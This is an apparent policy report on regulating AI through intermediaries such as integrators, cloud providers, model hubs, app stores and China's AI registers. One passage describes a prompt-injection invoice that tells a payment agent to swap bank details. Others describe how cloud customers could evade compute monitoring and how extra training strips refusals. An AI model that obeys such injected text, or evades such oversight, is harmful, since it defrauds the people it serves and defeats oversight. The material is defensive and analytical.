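No major market had a type-approval system designed for humanoids in 2026. The EU treats humanoids as machinery, and for most machinery, manufacturers themselves declare that their products meet the rules. A new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, will require an independent assessment where a machine relies on self-evolving machine learning for a safety function. China published a framework of standards for humanoids in 2026, which sets out what to standardise but does not require anyone to seek approval.

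Engineers are still working out what makes a humanoid robot safe. An industrial arm has an emergency stop that cuts its power, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on someone nearby. The International Organization for Standardization is writing a standard for industrial robots that have to balance actively, but until there is an agreed test, an approval authority would have little to check.

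Drones have had rules for longer, but their safeguards can still depend on the manufacturer's goodwill. The Chinese company DJI, which dominates the market for consumer and commercial drones, used to block its drones from taking off near airports and other sensitive places, though American regulators had never required this. In January 2025, DJI changed its software in the United States to replace the blocks with warnings that a pilot could dismiss, and explained that responsibility belonged with the operator. No law prevented DJI from removing this safeguard, which had covered a large part of the country's drones. The FCC has since added new foreign-made drones to its Covered List, but that doesn't restore the blocks on drones people already own.

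### Phones and computers that run their own models

China is even more important in assembling phones and computers. Rhodium Group reports that between 2017 and 2023 China's share of smartphone exports fell only from 50 to 47 per cent, and its share of laptop and tablet exports from 69 to 67 per cent. But Apple, in California, decides which software an iPhone accepts, not the factory in China that assembles it, so export shares are a poor guide to who could oversee AI on these devices.

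Computers are harder to oversee than cars because they run any software the owner installs. A car has a few functions that an authority can test, but a laptop running an open-weight model might translate a letter or write a fraudulent one, and its chip does much the same arithmetic for both tasks.

In 2021 Nvidia tried to restrict one use of a general-purpose chip. It designed its RTX 3060 graphics card to run at about half speed when it detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, because miners were buying up cards meant for gamers. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit. It improved the restriction on later cards, but by 2022 mining software could bypass it completely. Distinguishing fraud from honest writing would be far harder, because Ethereum mining has an unusually recognisable pattern of calculation. On-chip mechanisms for data centres have an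 easier task, since they only need to establish where large numbers of chips are or how much work the chips do.

Rules for phones and computers can still make them harder to attack. From December 2027, when it applies in full, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of most connected products to provide security updates, generally for at least five years. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. These duties protect an AI system from intruders but don't limit what its owner does with it.

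### What the five questions show

| Question | Cars and robotaxis | Humanoids and drones | Phones and computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the risky activity | Nearly all automated driving on public roads | Most, although hobbyists can build drones from parts | Small, since an owner can install any model that fits |
| Ease of going elsewhere | Low, because it means buying another vehicle | Moderate, and higher for robots that accept other software | High, through another computer or a cloud service |
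| What the maker can see | Location, speed and often camera images | Flight or sensor records, if the machine is online | Faults and software versions, but rarely what a local model writes |
| Power to stop or repair | Strong, although the repair may not work | Strong for machines that accept updates | Good for security flaws, weak for a model the owner has copied |
| Government that can bind it | Any that controls sales or road use | The importing country, with few rules specific to robots | The country of sale, with little control over later use |

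Oversight would have much more leverage through a robotaxi company than through a laptop maker. If one brand sold a quarter of all computers and could block every fraudulent use of AI on them, but 90 per cent of the fraudsters switched to another brand, it would prevent only 2.5 per cent of fraudulent uses (0.25 × 1 × 0.1). Waymo, by contrast, can't respond to a ban in California by moving its San Francisco passengers to another state.

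Machines in homes and factories fall between these cases. A regulator would have most leverage over a robot whose maker supplies the body, the AI model and the updates. If makers start to sell robots on which customers install their own AI, as they already do with some research robots, the robot will become more like a laptop, and the duties would have to move to whoever writes the software.

### One update for every machine

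A company that can repair all its machines at once with an update can also break them that way. In October 2025 an update from Jeep caused some of its hybrid Wranglers to lose power, in some cases while people were driving. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. Both were accidents, but an intruder could do the same on purpose, as with solar inverters.

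Manufacturers can limit the damage from a faulty update by releasing updates in stages. If an update stalls one car in a thousand, sending it to 2 million cars at once would stall 2,000. Sending it to 1 per cent of them first would stall about 20, and engineers could then halt the release. Staging has a drawback when attackers are already exploiting a flaw, because the last cars to get the repair stay exposed for longer. A rule could require stages for ordinary updates and allow faster release in an emergency, provided the car can go back to its earlier software.

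Regulators face a similar risk when they ask for remote control. A law that made every robot obey a stop command from its manufacturer would help if a model started to behave dangerously, but intruders could misuse the command, as they have misused police access to phone networks. Even a legitimate command could repeat Germany's 50.2 Hz problem by stopping many machines at once. One car that stops in its lane when it loses contact with its maker may be safe, but if every car in a city did this, they would block ambulances.

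## Integrators and cloud providers

A carmaker chooses the AI in its cars, limits what that AI can do and issues fixes. In office software, these powers usually belong to separate companies. An integrator builds a model into a working product, and a cloud provider often owns the computers that run it. A regulator can act through either company even if it has no power over the laboratory that trained the model.

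### What an integrator controls

A wholesaler that receives 2,000 invoices a day might buy an AI agent to pay them. The agent compares each invoice with the original order and prepares a bank transfer. A fraudster could send an invoice containing hidden instructions to replace a supplier's bank details with the fraudster's own, an attack security engineers call prompt injection. The model's maker influences how likely the model is to follow those instructions, but the integrator decides whether the agent can move any money if it does.

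If the agent has no tool for changing bank details, it cannot carry out the instruction. The integrator also decides which data the agent can open. The integrator can give the agent the same access rights as the employee using it, so that a junior clerk can't use it to look up salaries. Many companies lack the means to do this. *The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026) cites evidence that most corporate connections to generative AI lack single sign-on, the system through which companies normally control who can open what.

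Human approval is a further safeguard, but it takes time. A clerk who needs three minutes per payment would take 100 hours to check all 2,000. If the agent refers only payments above €10,000 and payments to new accounts, and these make up 4 per cent of all payments, the clerk would need four hours to check the 80 referred. A fraudster who learns the limit may ask for €9,900, so the integrator might also cap the total that each supplier can receive in a day.

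Logs of what the agent read and did let the wholesaler search for other invoices with the same hidden text. If the model keeps following such text, the integrator can replace the model and keep the permissions, approvals and logs. The integrator would have to repeat its tests, because a new model may misuse the same tools in a different way.

Costa argues that this kind of work, more than the choice of model, decides whether a company's AI project succeeds. Costa works for HCLTech, which sells such work, and several of the paper's figures are illustrations rather than measurements. But the paper's requirements for a usable agent include monitoring, logs, a route to a human and clear accountability, which a regulator would also want. Only a minority of organisations report having them throughout the business.

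### How concentrated the two groups are

Three American companies dominate the cloud. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, put their combined share at nearly three-quarters of the world market (Gambacorta and Shreeti, *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, 2025). According to Lehmacher's *Where Does Your AI Actually Run?*, that figure is for 2023 and covers only infrastructure as a service, meaning rented computers and storage. The BIS figures for their share of cloud computing as a whole are lower.

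The table shows newer figures from the market research firm Synergy Research Group on what companies spend on cloud infrastructure services. The figures come from Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) and Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026).

| Estimate | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS, all cloud computing | 31% | 24% | 11% | 66% |
| Synergy, third quarter of 2025 | 29% | 20% | 13% | 63% (before rounding) |
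| Synergy, third quarter of 2026 | 26% | 19% | 16% | 61% |

The combined share fell slightly in a year when quarterly spending grew by 55 per cent to $168 billion. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has 3 per cent of the market, and Anthropic has 2 per cent.

None of these figures isolates AI, but chip ownership gives a partial check. Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle as the largest owners of Nvidia computing power, and Nvidia's four or five biggest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. However, Meta uses its chips mostly for its own products, so owning many chips does not necessarily mean having many cloud customers to oversee.

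TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3* reports an estimate that 36 per cent of all computing workloads ran in the cloud in 2025, and an equal share ran on companies' own premises. If the three leaders' share of cloud workloads matches their 61 per cent share of spending, they run about 22 per cent of all workloads (0.36 × 0.61). Their share of AI workloads may be higher, because the best chips are expensive and hard to get.

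Comparable figures for integrators are hard to find. Business-software firms often sell AI as part of a larger subscription. The consultancy Accenture reported $5.9 billion of new generative-AI orders in its 2025 financial year, but that figure doesn't measure its market share. OpenAI and Anthropic also send engineers to build systems for large customers, which makes them integrators of unknown size. A regulator could collect the missing data for its own sector by asking every hospital or bank who built its agents.

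The same company may be both an integrator and a cloud provider. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) finds that the largest listed American AI companies each worked in about two of the supply chain's five layers in the early 2000s and now work in three or four. A cloud provider that suspends a customer may therefore lose revenue from its model and software as well as its computers.

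Customers can find it hard to leave a cloud provider. Gambacorta and Shreeti list fees for moving data out, proprietary software and bundled services among the obstacles, and *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) counts market concentration as one of five features that impede competition. The EU's Data Act is due to ban switching charges from January 2027. This should help customers, but it will also make it cheaper to leave a provider that enforces safety rules, so those rules would need to cover all the main providers.

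### Governing through the cloud

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that cloud providers help oversee AI much as banks help prevent money laundering. Banks check who their customers are, keep records, look for suspicious activity and sometimes refuse service, and the paper gives cloud providers four similar roles. It concentrates on customers who train or run frontier models at large scale, and the roles change when the concern is everyday inference.

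| Role | Training a frontier model | Running a model in a product |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Stop thieves from copying a secret model | Keep services running and customers' data safe, since anyone can already copy an open-weight model |
| Record keeper | Show who rented enough chips for a very large run | Show how much each customer uses, and help trace a customer after an incident |
| Verifier | Check a customer's identity and the size and likely type of a run | Check identity and estimate the scale of a service, but not its purpose |
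| Enforcer | Refuse chips until the developer meets legal conditions | Close an account, which may also stop a hospital's bookings |

A provider can calculate an upper limit on a customer's computing from its billing records, without opening the customer's files. The records show how many chips the customer rented and for how long. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, 1,000 chips can perform at most 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 30 days. The provider can therefore rule out a training run of 10^26 operations on those chips in that time.

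Power use and network traffic help show what kind of work the chips did. In a large training run, thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data with one another in regular patterns and communicate little with the internet. A service that answers requests from the public must communicate with the internet constantly, and its workload usually rises and falls with demand.

Heim and colleagues cite tests in which software distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95 per cent accuracy. They warn that researchers mostly ran the workloads themselves and that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high. With that error rate, if a provider checked 10,000 jobs and five were undeclared frontier training runs, it would flag about five real cases and 500 false alarms. If it first excluded customers without enough chips for such a run, and 20 remained, it could expect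 fewer than one false alarm.

Customers could disguise a training run, which usually makes it less efficient, or divide it among providers. Heim and colleagues argue that dividing a run is difficult. If a new model needs ten times the threshold amount of compute, its developer would have to use more than ten providers to stay below the threshold with each. This argument is weaker now that some Claude models have advanced the frontier through better algorithms without crossing the 10^26 threshold.

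Cloud providers that only rent out machines normally can't tell which model a customer is running, what data it uses or whether it has passed a safety test. To find out, they would have to inspect code and data that they have agreed by contract to leave alone. "Confidential computing" might help, because it uses protected areas of a chip to let a customer prove one fact without revealing anything else. For example, a hospital could prove that it was running an approved version of a model. When Heim and colleagues wrote, nobody had fully tested these techniques for such checks in commercial use.

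The plan also lost its main legal support in the United States in January 2025, when President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The paper had used that order as its example, including the requirement that cloud providers report foreign customers who trained very large models.

Filtering customers by size works much less well for inference, because each task needs little computing. At the Hokkaido server's rate of half a processor per request, a fraudster running ten agents would need about five processors, the same as a small company running ten agents for legitimate work. Heim and colleagues suggest that rules for deployment could consider a system's scale, its access to the outside world and its ability to act without supervision. A cloud provider can estimate the scale, but the integrator knows what the system can access and how it is supervised.

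Cloud providers have more control over deployed AI when they sell ready-made access to a model than when they rent out machines, though Heim and colleagues leave these services outside their main proposal. The providers run the model themselves, know which version each customer uses and can withdraw it. They can also screen requests automatically, although a request, such as one for a phishing email, may not reveal its purpose.

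### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act gives most duties for a high-risk system to its provider, which is normally the integrator. Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. If a hospital bought an agent for routine appointments and then used it to decide which emergency patients doctors see first, the hospital would become the provider, because the Act classes emergency triage as high-risk. The original provider would no longer have a provider's duties for that system, but would have to give the hospital the necessary information and technical access unless it had clearly ruled out such a change.

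Most of the duties that come with this status have not started, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). But most of the AI Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, so an integrator that sells a booking agent must normally make sure patients know they are dealing with AI.

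A separate test covers companies that modify a general-purpose model. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies a model counts as the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10^24 operations, the threshold is 10^24 operations. An integrator that adapts the model with 3 × 10^20 operations uses 0.03% of that.

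Even a company above the compute threshold has duties only for its own changes. Compute is a poor measure of how much those changes matter. A little extra training can remove a model's refusals, and a company can give an agent a payment tool without any training.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to both developers and deployers. It prohibits AI intended to cause certain harms, such as encouraging suicide or discriminating unlawfully, and requires health-care providers to tell patients when AI is used in their care. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and a company has 60 days to correct a violation. Because the prohibitions depend on intent, they would not cover an agent that mistakenly told a patient with chest pain to wait.

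Colorado's law, as passed in 2024, was more demanding. Organisations that used AI in important decisions, such as hiring or health care, would have to assess its effects and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Legislators have since pushed back the law's start date, as the EU did with its high-risk rules.

### Liability and insurance

Even without these laws, deployers and integrators can both face claims over a product that neither built alone. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That year, a federal judge in California let a job applicant sue Workday, whose software screens candidates, on the theory that the company had acted as an agent of the employers who rejected him.

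The EU's new Product Liability Directive will increase the pressure on integrators. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An integrator can be liable for a defective open-source component in its product even if the component's author released it non-commercially and is not liable. A patient harmed by the scheduling agent could claim under the directive, but the wholesaler would have to rely on its contract with the integrator because the directive compensates only individuals.

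A court can also order a company to disclose evidence and presume that its product is defective if it refuses. A company therefore gains less by hiding incriminating logs, though it may still gain by never keeping them. The AI Act's logging rules would partly address this problem, but only for high-risk systems and not before December 2027.

Insurers could add pressure by charging less for agents with tight permissions and good logs, but some are withdrawing cover instead. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. A narrower version removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion for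 policies that cover company directors and professional errors. Professional-error policies matter more to the wholesaler's integrator, since general liability insurance usually doesn't cover purely financial losses.

Other insurers sell cover for AI failures. Since 2025 the Canadian company Armilla has offered a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay damages and legal costs when an AI product performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses the product before insuring it, so a later fall in accuracy, for example from 95 to 85 per cent, could support a claim.

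Insurance is still a weak substitute for regulation. Insurers have little claims history for setting prices, and one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once. If a policy excludes a claim, the integrator has to pay the victim itself and may not have enough money. If an uninsured firm with €500,000 in assets owes an injured patient €3 million, the patient can recover at most a sixth of it.

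### How far these duties can go

Integrators cannot inspect a model's training, and testing may miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions, but they can limit what the model can do. In the invoice example, the model has no tool for changing bank details, so it cannot change them whether it has a hidden flaw or misinterprets its input. This protection is weaker when the model's words can themselves cause harm, as with bad medical advice. In such cases, integrators need information from model makers.

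Small firms may be unable to meet the duties. The amended AI Act gives smaller companies simpler paperwork and lower penalties, but White & Case point out that many of the substantive requirements remain. Colorado's law, as passed, exempted many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from its impact assessments. But the number of employees is a poor guide to risk, because a firm of ten programmers could supply agents to 200 hospitals. A better rule would depend on how many people an agent affects and what it can do, and would let small firms reuse components that someone else has already tested.

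Users can also host open-weight models themselves. This seriously weakens oversight through cloud providers but weakens oversight of integrators less, because a hospital with its own server may still buy its agent from a software firm. If the hospital builds the agent itself, a regulator can give it the integrator's duties. Neither kind of oversight would stop a fraudster who downloads a model and writes the surrounding software.

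| Question | Integrators | Cloud providers renting out machines | Cloud providers selling access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What share of the risky activity passes through them? | Probably most errors by agents that organisations buy, but little deliberate crime | Most large training runs outside companies' own data centres, and an unknown share of inference | An unknown share, mainly of ordinary business use |
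| How easily can users go elsewhere? | With difficulty once an agent is part of daily work | Easily for small workloads, much less so for very large ones | Easily, if an open-weight model is good enough |
| What can they see? | Tools, permissions and usually logs, but not the model's training | Identity, scale and patterns of use | The model in use and, where contracts allow, requests |
| Can they stop or repair anything? | Yes, including a single faulty function | They can close an account but not repair an agent | They can block requests or replace a model |
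| Which government can bind them? | The one where they sell, though small foreign firms may be hard to pursue | Mainly the United States, and others where providers have data centres or customers | The same |

The best target for oversight depends on the risk, as two examples with invented numbers illustrate. Suppose integrators supply the agents behind 70 of every 100 harmful errors, a rule would prevent 60 per cent of those, and 10 per cent of customers would switch to agents the rule does not cover. The rule would then prevent about 38 of every 100 errors (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9). For fraud, suppose 40 of every 100 AI-written frauds pass through cloud model services, which could catch half of them, but 90 per cent of the fraudsters caught would switch to a downloaded model. The services would then prevent only 2 of every 100 frauds (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1).

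## Data platforms, model hubs and app stores

A fraudster who writes his own software can avoid integrators and cloud providers, but he still has to get a model from somewhere. An honest software firm also needs its customers' data, and often has to get its app onto their phones. Model hubs, data platforms and app stores control access to models, data and phones. They already turn people away for their own reasons, and the results give some idea of what would happen if a regulator asked them to do it for safety.

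### Slack closes its archive

Salesforce, a business-software company, owns the workplace messaging service Slack. Outside programs read Slack messages through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data from another. Glean, a start-up whose AI answers employees' questions by searching their company's software, made one such program. Glean covers about 100 platforms, according to Computerworld's *Salesforce changes Slack API terms to block bulk data access for LLMs*. It copied Slack messages into its own index so that it could answer quickly.

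In May 2025 Salesforce changed Slack's terms so that Glean and other firms could no longer index, copy or store Slack data long-term (Cyprus Mail, *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data according to reports*, 2025). The ban applied even if Slack's customers gave permission, as *Salesforce Blocks AI Rivals From Using Slack Data* (McLaughlin and Palazzolo) first reported. Glean warned its customers that the change would make it harder for them to use their own data with the AI platform they had chosen.

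Slack also set technical limits on new commercial apps from outside its own marketplace. Such an app can request a channel's history once a minute and receive at most 15 messages each time. At that rate, copying a million messages would take about 46 days.

Salesforce confirmed the change to Reuters and said it was meant to protect customers' data (Reuters, 2025, *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data, The Information reports*). The motive was probably commercial, at least in large part. Salesforce sells AI features for Slack that compete with Glean's, and protecting customers' privacy doesn't easily explain why customers could not consent.

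Still, outside access can be dangerous. In August 2025, hackers stole access tokens for Drift, an AI chat tool that many companies had connected to their Salesforce databases, and used them to copy data from hundreds of those companies. After more than a week, Salesforce and Drift's owner cancelled all the tokens, which cut off the hackers everywhere but also cut off every company using Drift legitimately.

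A data platform can record which program requested which records and on whose behalf. Once another firm has copied the data, the platform can't see how anyone uses that copy, and cancelling that firm's access key doesn't delete it. Slack's ban on long-term storage therefore has a safety benefit, whatever Salesforce's reasons for it, because Slack can still monitor and cut off a program that has to request each message again. A hospital's record system could impose the same ban on booking agents.

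### European rules that open the data

The EU's Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, instead makes it harder for companies to keep customers' data from other companies. The user of a connected machine can have its data sent to another company, so a tractor maker can't reserve a farmer's sensor readings for its own AI service. Providers of online business software must let departing customers take their data with them. They must also offer open interfaces free of charge, including for customers who want to use two services side by side. Glean's European customers might cite this requirement against terms like Slack's.

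These rules protect competition, but they also make it harder for a platform to refuse an unsafe AI system. The Act leaves some room for safety by letting a manufacturer and a user agree to restrict sharing of a machine's data if sharing it would undermine legal security requirements and seriously endanger people. A similar rule for AI agents could let the operator of a record system reject any agent that had failed a published test, provided that the operator's own agent had to pass the same test. Without that condition, a company like Salesforce could call almost any competitor's agent unsafe.

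### How model hubs moderate uploads

Hugging Face hosts many kinds of model, while Civitai specialises in models that generate images. Many of Civitai's files were small add-ons that adapted an existing image model to produce one style or one person's likeness. In 2025 Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute counted almost 35,000 downloadable models for generating images of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and 96 per cent of the models depicted women. Making one could take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a good home computer.

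A hub can reject a file, delete it, or make users identify themselves and accept conditions before they download it. It sees who uploaded a model and how often people downloaded it, but not how they used it afterwards. Civitai could see more than most hubs because it also ran models on its own servers, where it could screen each request.

Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale examined incidents at Hugging Face, Civitai and the code-sharing site GitHub in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2024). They found that hubs relied on licences, limits on access, automated screening and open discussion of their rules, and judged these practices important but limited. Moderation is difficult partly because a model can contain harmful content and also be a tool with countless uses. Hubs can scan a file for code that would attack the computer that opens it, but they cannot determine what images a model will generate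 by scanning its parameters. A celebrity's name in a model's title can indicate that it generates images of that person, but the uploader can remove the name.

### Civitai loses its card payments

Pressure from payment companies changed Civitai's policies more than years of criticism had. In April 2025, the site responded by banning depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes. It also stopped users from earning money on content that showed real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

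These concessions weren't enough. In May, Civitai announced that its card processor would stop service on the 23rd, so users could no longer buy "Buzz", the site's currency for generating images (404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). The processor left a day early, without warning. Civitai promised to accept cryptocurrency and bank transfers within a week and cards again within a month (Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025*, 2025).

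That month Civitai also banned models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site blamed both payment companies and new laws in the United States and Europe. A second site, Tensor.Art, "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models and blamed payment processors (404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*).

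Civitai's users had already begun to save the banned files, and they uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about a seventh of the Oxford researchers' count. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, and nobody can count the copies on private computers, but the gap suggests that the ban made many of these models harder for newcomers to find.

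### Why removal comes too late

A hub that deletes an image-generating model can store the file's digital fingerprint and block later uploads of the same file. An uploader can easily evade this check, because changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint but leaves the model's images looking the same.

The number of existing copies matters even more. Suppose each person who downloads a model has a 1 per cent chance of sharing it again after a ban. The chance that at least one of *n* people does so is

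1 − 0.99^n

This is about 10 per cent with ten downloads, 63 per cent with 100 and over 99.99 per cent with 1,000. A hub can therefore achieve much more by checking a model before publication, or holding back a doubtful one for a few days, than by deleting it after it has become popular. Even an early check won't stop someone from making a new model of a classmate, which can take 15 minutes.

### App stores and "nudify" apps

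Apple and Google review apps before they list them and can remove them later. Both companies prohibit apps that undress people in photographs, but many such apps have passed their reviews. The most detailed counts come from the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, which published the first, *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, in January 2026. The group's researchers used AI-generated pictures of fictional women and asked each app to undress them or put their faces on naked bodies.

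| Investigation in 2026 | Apps found | Apps removed |
|---|---|---|
| January, both stores | 47 at Apple, 55 at Google, with 38 in both | 28 by Apple's count, 31 at Google |
| April, top search results | 18 at Apple, 20 at Google | 15 at Apple, 7 at Google |
| October, accounts for a 13-year-old | 135 in total | 25 at Apple, 6 at Google |
| November, a single hidden network | More than 400 apps and websites | 19 at Apple |

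The April figures are from the Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, and the October total is from its *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026). The Taiwanese outlet SunMedia reported the October removals. The rows don't show whether the problem grew, because each investigation searched differently.

Apple removed 28 apps in January and later restored two after their developers fixed the problems, according to the news site ForkLog. Other apps changed without being removed. DreamFace and RemakeFace, both on Google's store, had produced nude images, but when researchers tested them again in April, the most revealing images they produced showed people in bikinis. Counts of removals therefore miss some of the changes that stores achieved by threatening removal.

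Many face-swapping apps that look harmless can make sexual images of a person without consent. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 of these apps from the Apple and Google stores, and 109 could do this. Another 16 refused only some attempts, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used*.

The stores also helped people find the apps. In April, about 40 per cent of the top results for terms such as "nudify" and "face swap" could undress women or show them in very little clothing, and both stores ran advertisements for such apps. By October the stores had blocked searches for "nudify", "undress" and "deepnude", but the researchers still found many of these apps using less explicit terms. Apple and Google take up to 30 per cent of what users pay inside an app. The apps found in January had earned $117 million over their lifetimes, so the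 stores' share could have been as much as $35 million. That is little money for either company, but it gives them a reason to prefer warnings to removals.

### What a store's reviewers miss

A reviewer tests the version that the developer submits. Gangwar (2026) explains in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* that the apps in the November network looked like ordinary tools and revealed their deepfake features only after installation. AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026) reports Apple's 19 removals. Many AI apps do their processing on a remote server, so a developer can change what the app does without submitting a new version.

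Both stores also base age ratings on developers' own descriptions, and one face-swapping app with a sexually explicit advertisement was rated suitable for ages four and over. Even with parental controls on, the 13-year-old's accounts could download 24 of the apps from Apple and 51 from Google.

Removal often came too late for phones that already had the app. The Tech Transparency Project found that apps kept working on its test phones after the stores had dropped them. Stores can do more than delist an app. Google has remotely deleted malicious software from people's phones since 2010, but a store that did so routinely would have a great deal of power over its customers' devices.

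The April tests also uncovered a fault further up the supply chain. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had caused a scandal in January by undressing women and children in photographs. Apple threatened to remove the Grok app but did not, according to Apple World Today's *Apple and Google’s app stores continue to host dozens of ‘nudify’ apps* (2026). In April the Grok app refused to undress anyone, but a small Japanese developer's app that used Grok to generate images still made a topless picture. The developer had not known this was possible and tightened its moderation settings. A store could have removed that app, but only the developer or xAI could fix the fault.

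Outside pressure has had some effect. *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (Tate, 2026) reports that the city attorney sent both companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps in July. In October, three days after the watchdog group asked it for comment, Apple banned apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" and tightened its rules on hidden features. But so far the stores have acted mainly on lists that other people compiled, which suggests that they could find many of the apps themselves by running the same simple tests.

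European competition law also limits this kind of oversight. The Digital Markets Act requires Apple to let iPhone owners in the EU install apps from other companies' stores. In February 2025 one of those stores offered a pornographic app that Apple would not have allowed in its own. Apple still checks apps from other stores for malicious software, but it can't apply all its content rules to them.

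### China's registers and labels

China makes AI companies report their services to the government and makes app stores check them, which is the fullest trial so far of oversight through these intermediaries. The system grew in stages:

- Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion have had to file them with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). They describe what the algorithm does and assess its risks.
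- Since August 2023, a company that offers the public generative AI with such influence has had to undergo a security assessment and file the service. A firm that only calls on a filed model through an API can use a simpler local registration.
- Since September 2025, companies have had to put hidden labels in the data of AI-generated files, and visible labels on content that might mislead people. Social media platforms must look for the hidden labels and tell users what they find.
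- App stores must ask developers whether an app generates content with AI, and check its labelling documents before they list it.

The latest official count is in the CAC's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Yicai reported the June figures in *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and the August figures in *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Services filed | Apps and features registered |
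|---|---|---|
| 30 June | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October | 1,245 | 955 |

Registrations grew by 60 per cent in four months and filings by 26 per cent, so growth was faster among firms that build on someone else's model. The filings from September and October include three services that run on phones and one that simulates human companionship.

Each app must show the name and filing or registration number of the model it uses, either in a prominent place or on its product page. This could be useful after an accident. If a widely used model started giving dangerous medical advice, the CAC could look up the apps that had declared it and contact their makers. An American regulator would first have to ask companies which models their products used.

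### Does China enforce the rules?

The rules appear to have consequences. In August 2023, shortly before the generative AI rules took effect, Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese store. In April 2025 the CAC began a campaign against the misuse of AI, whose targets included unfiled services and tools that digitally undress people. By June the CAC had reported action against more than 3,500 AI products. These totals don't include offending products that stayed online, so they don't show what share the CAC caught.

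The labels are easier to evade than the registers. A screenshot of a picture normally doesn't keep its hidden label, and someone who runs an open-weight model at home can leave the label out. Labels therefore work mainly when people aren't trying to deceive anyone, although even that could reduce accidental confusion.

The system also has a large gap abroad, because the generative AI rules cover services for the public in mainland China but not those that a Chinese company offers only to foreigners. Investigators traced the hidden network of nudify apps to Chinese developers and a Hong Kong company, and those developers were selling through American stores. The rules also don't cover companies that use AI only internally.

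China uses the same process to control political speech and to make products safer. Its February 2024 technical standard for generative AI lists 31 risks. The first group covers content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. Other risks include discrimination, invasion of privacy and unreliable answers in medical services. A company must test its model on at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer.

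A filing number combines all these judgements, so a user can't tell from it whether a model gives sound medical advice or is merely careful about politics. A company also can't easily challenge a political decision that officials present as a safety concern. A government that copied the register without the censorship would still have a list of every AI service and a way to keep each one out of the app stores, which a later government might use for other purposes. China's system offers little evidence of how well legal limits and independent appeals would prevent that.

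### The leverage of each intermediary

| Question | Data platforms | Model hubs | App stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the risky activity | High for agents that need private records, low for fraud that needs none | Most public downloads of open-weight models, but little use of closed ones | Most apps on phones, but not websites |
| Ease of going elsewhere | Low while the customer's records stay on the platform | High, through another hub or a private copy | High for a determined user, lower for a casual one |
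| What it can see | Each request for data, until someone makes a lasting copy | Uploaders, files and download counts | The version under review, sales and complaints |
| Power to stop or repair | It can cancel access quickly but cannot retrieve copies | It can delete its own file only | It can remove an app from sale, but installed copies usually keep working |
| Government that can bind it | Any country where the platform has customers and staff | Mainly the United States, where Hugging Face and Civitai are based | The United States, and other countries for their national versions of the store |
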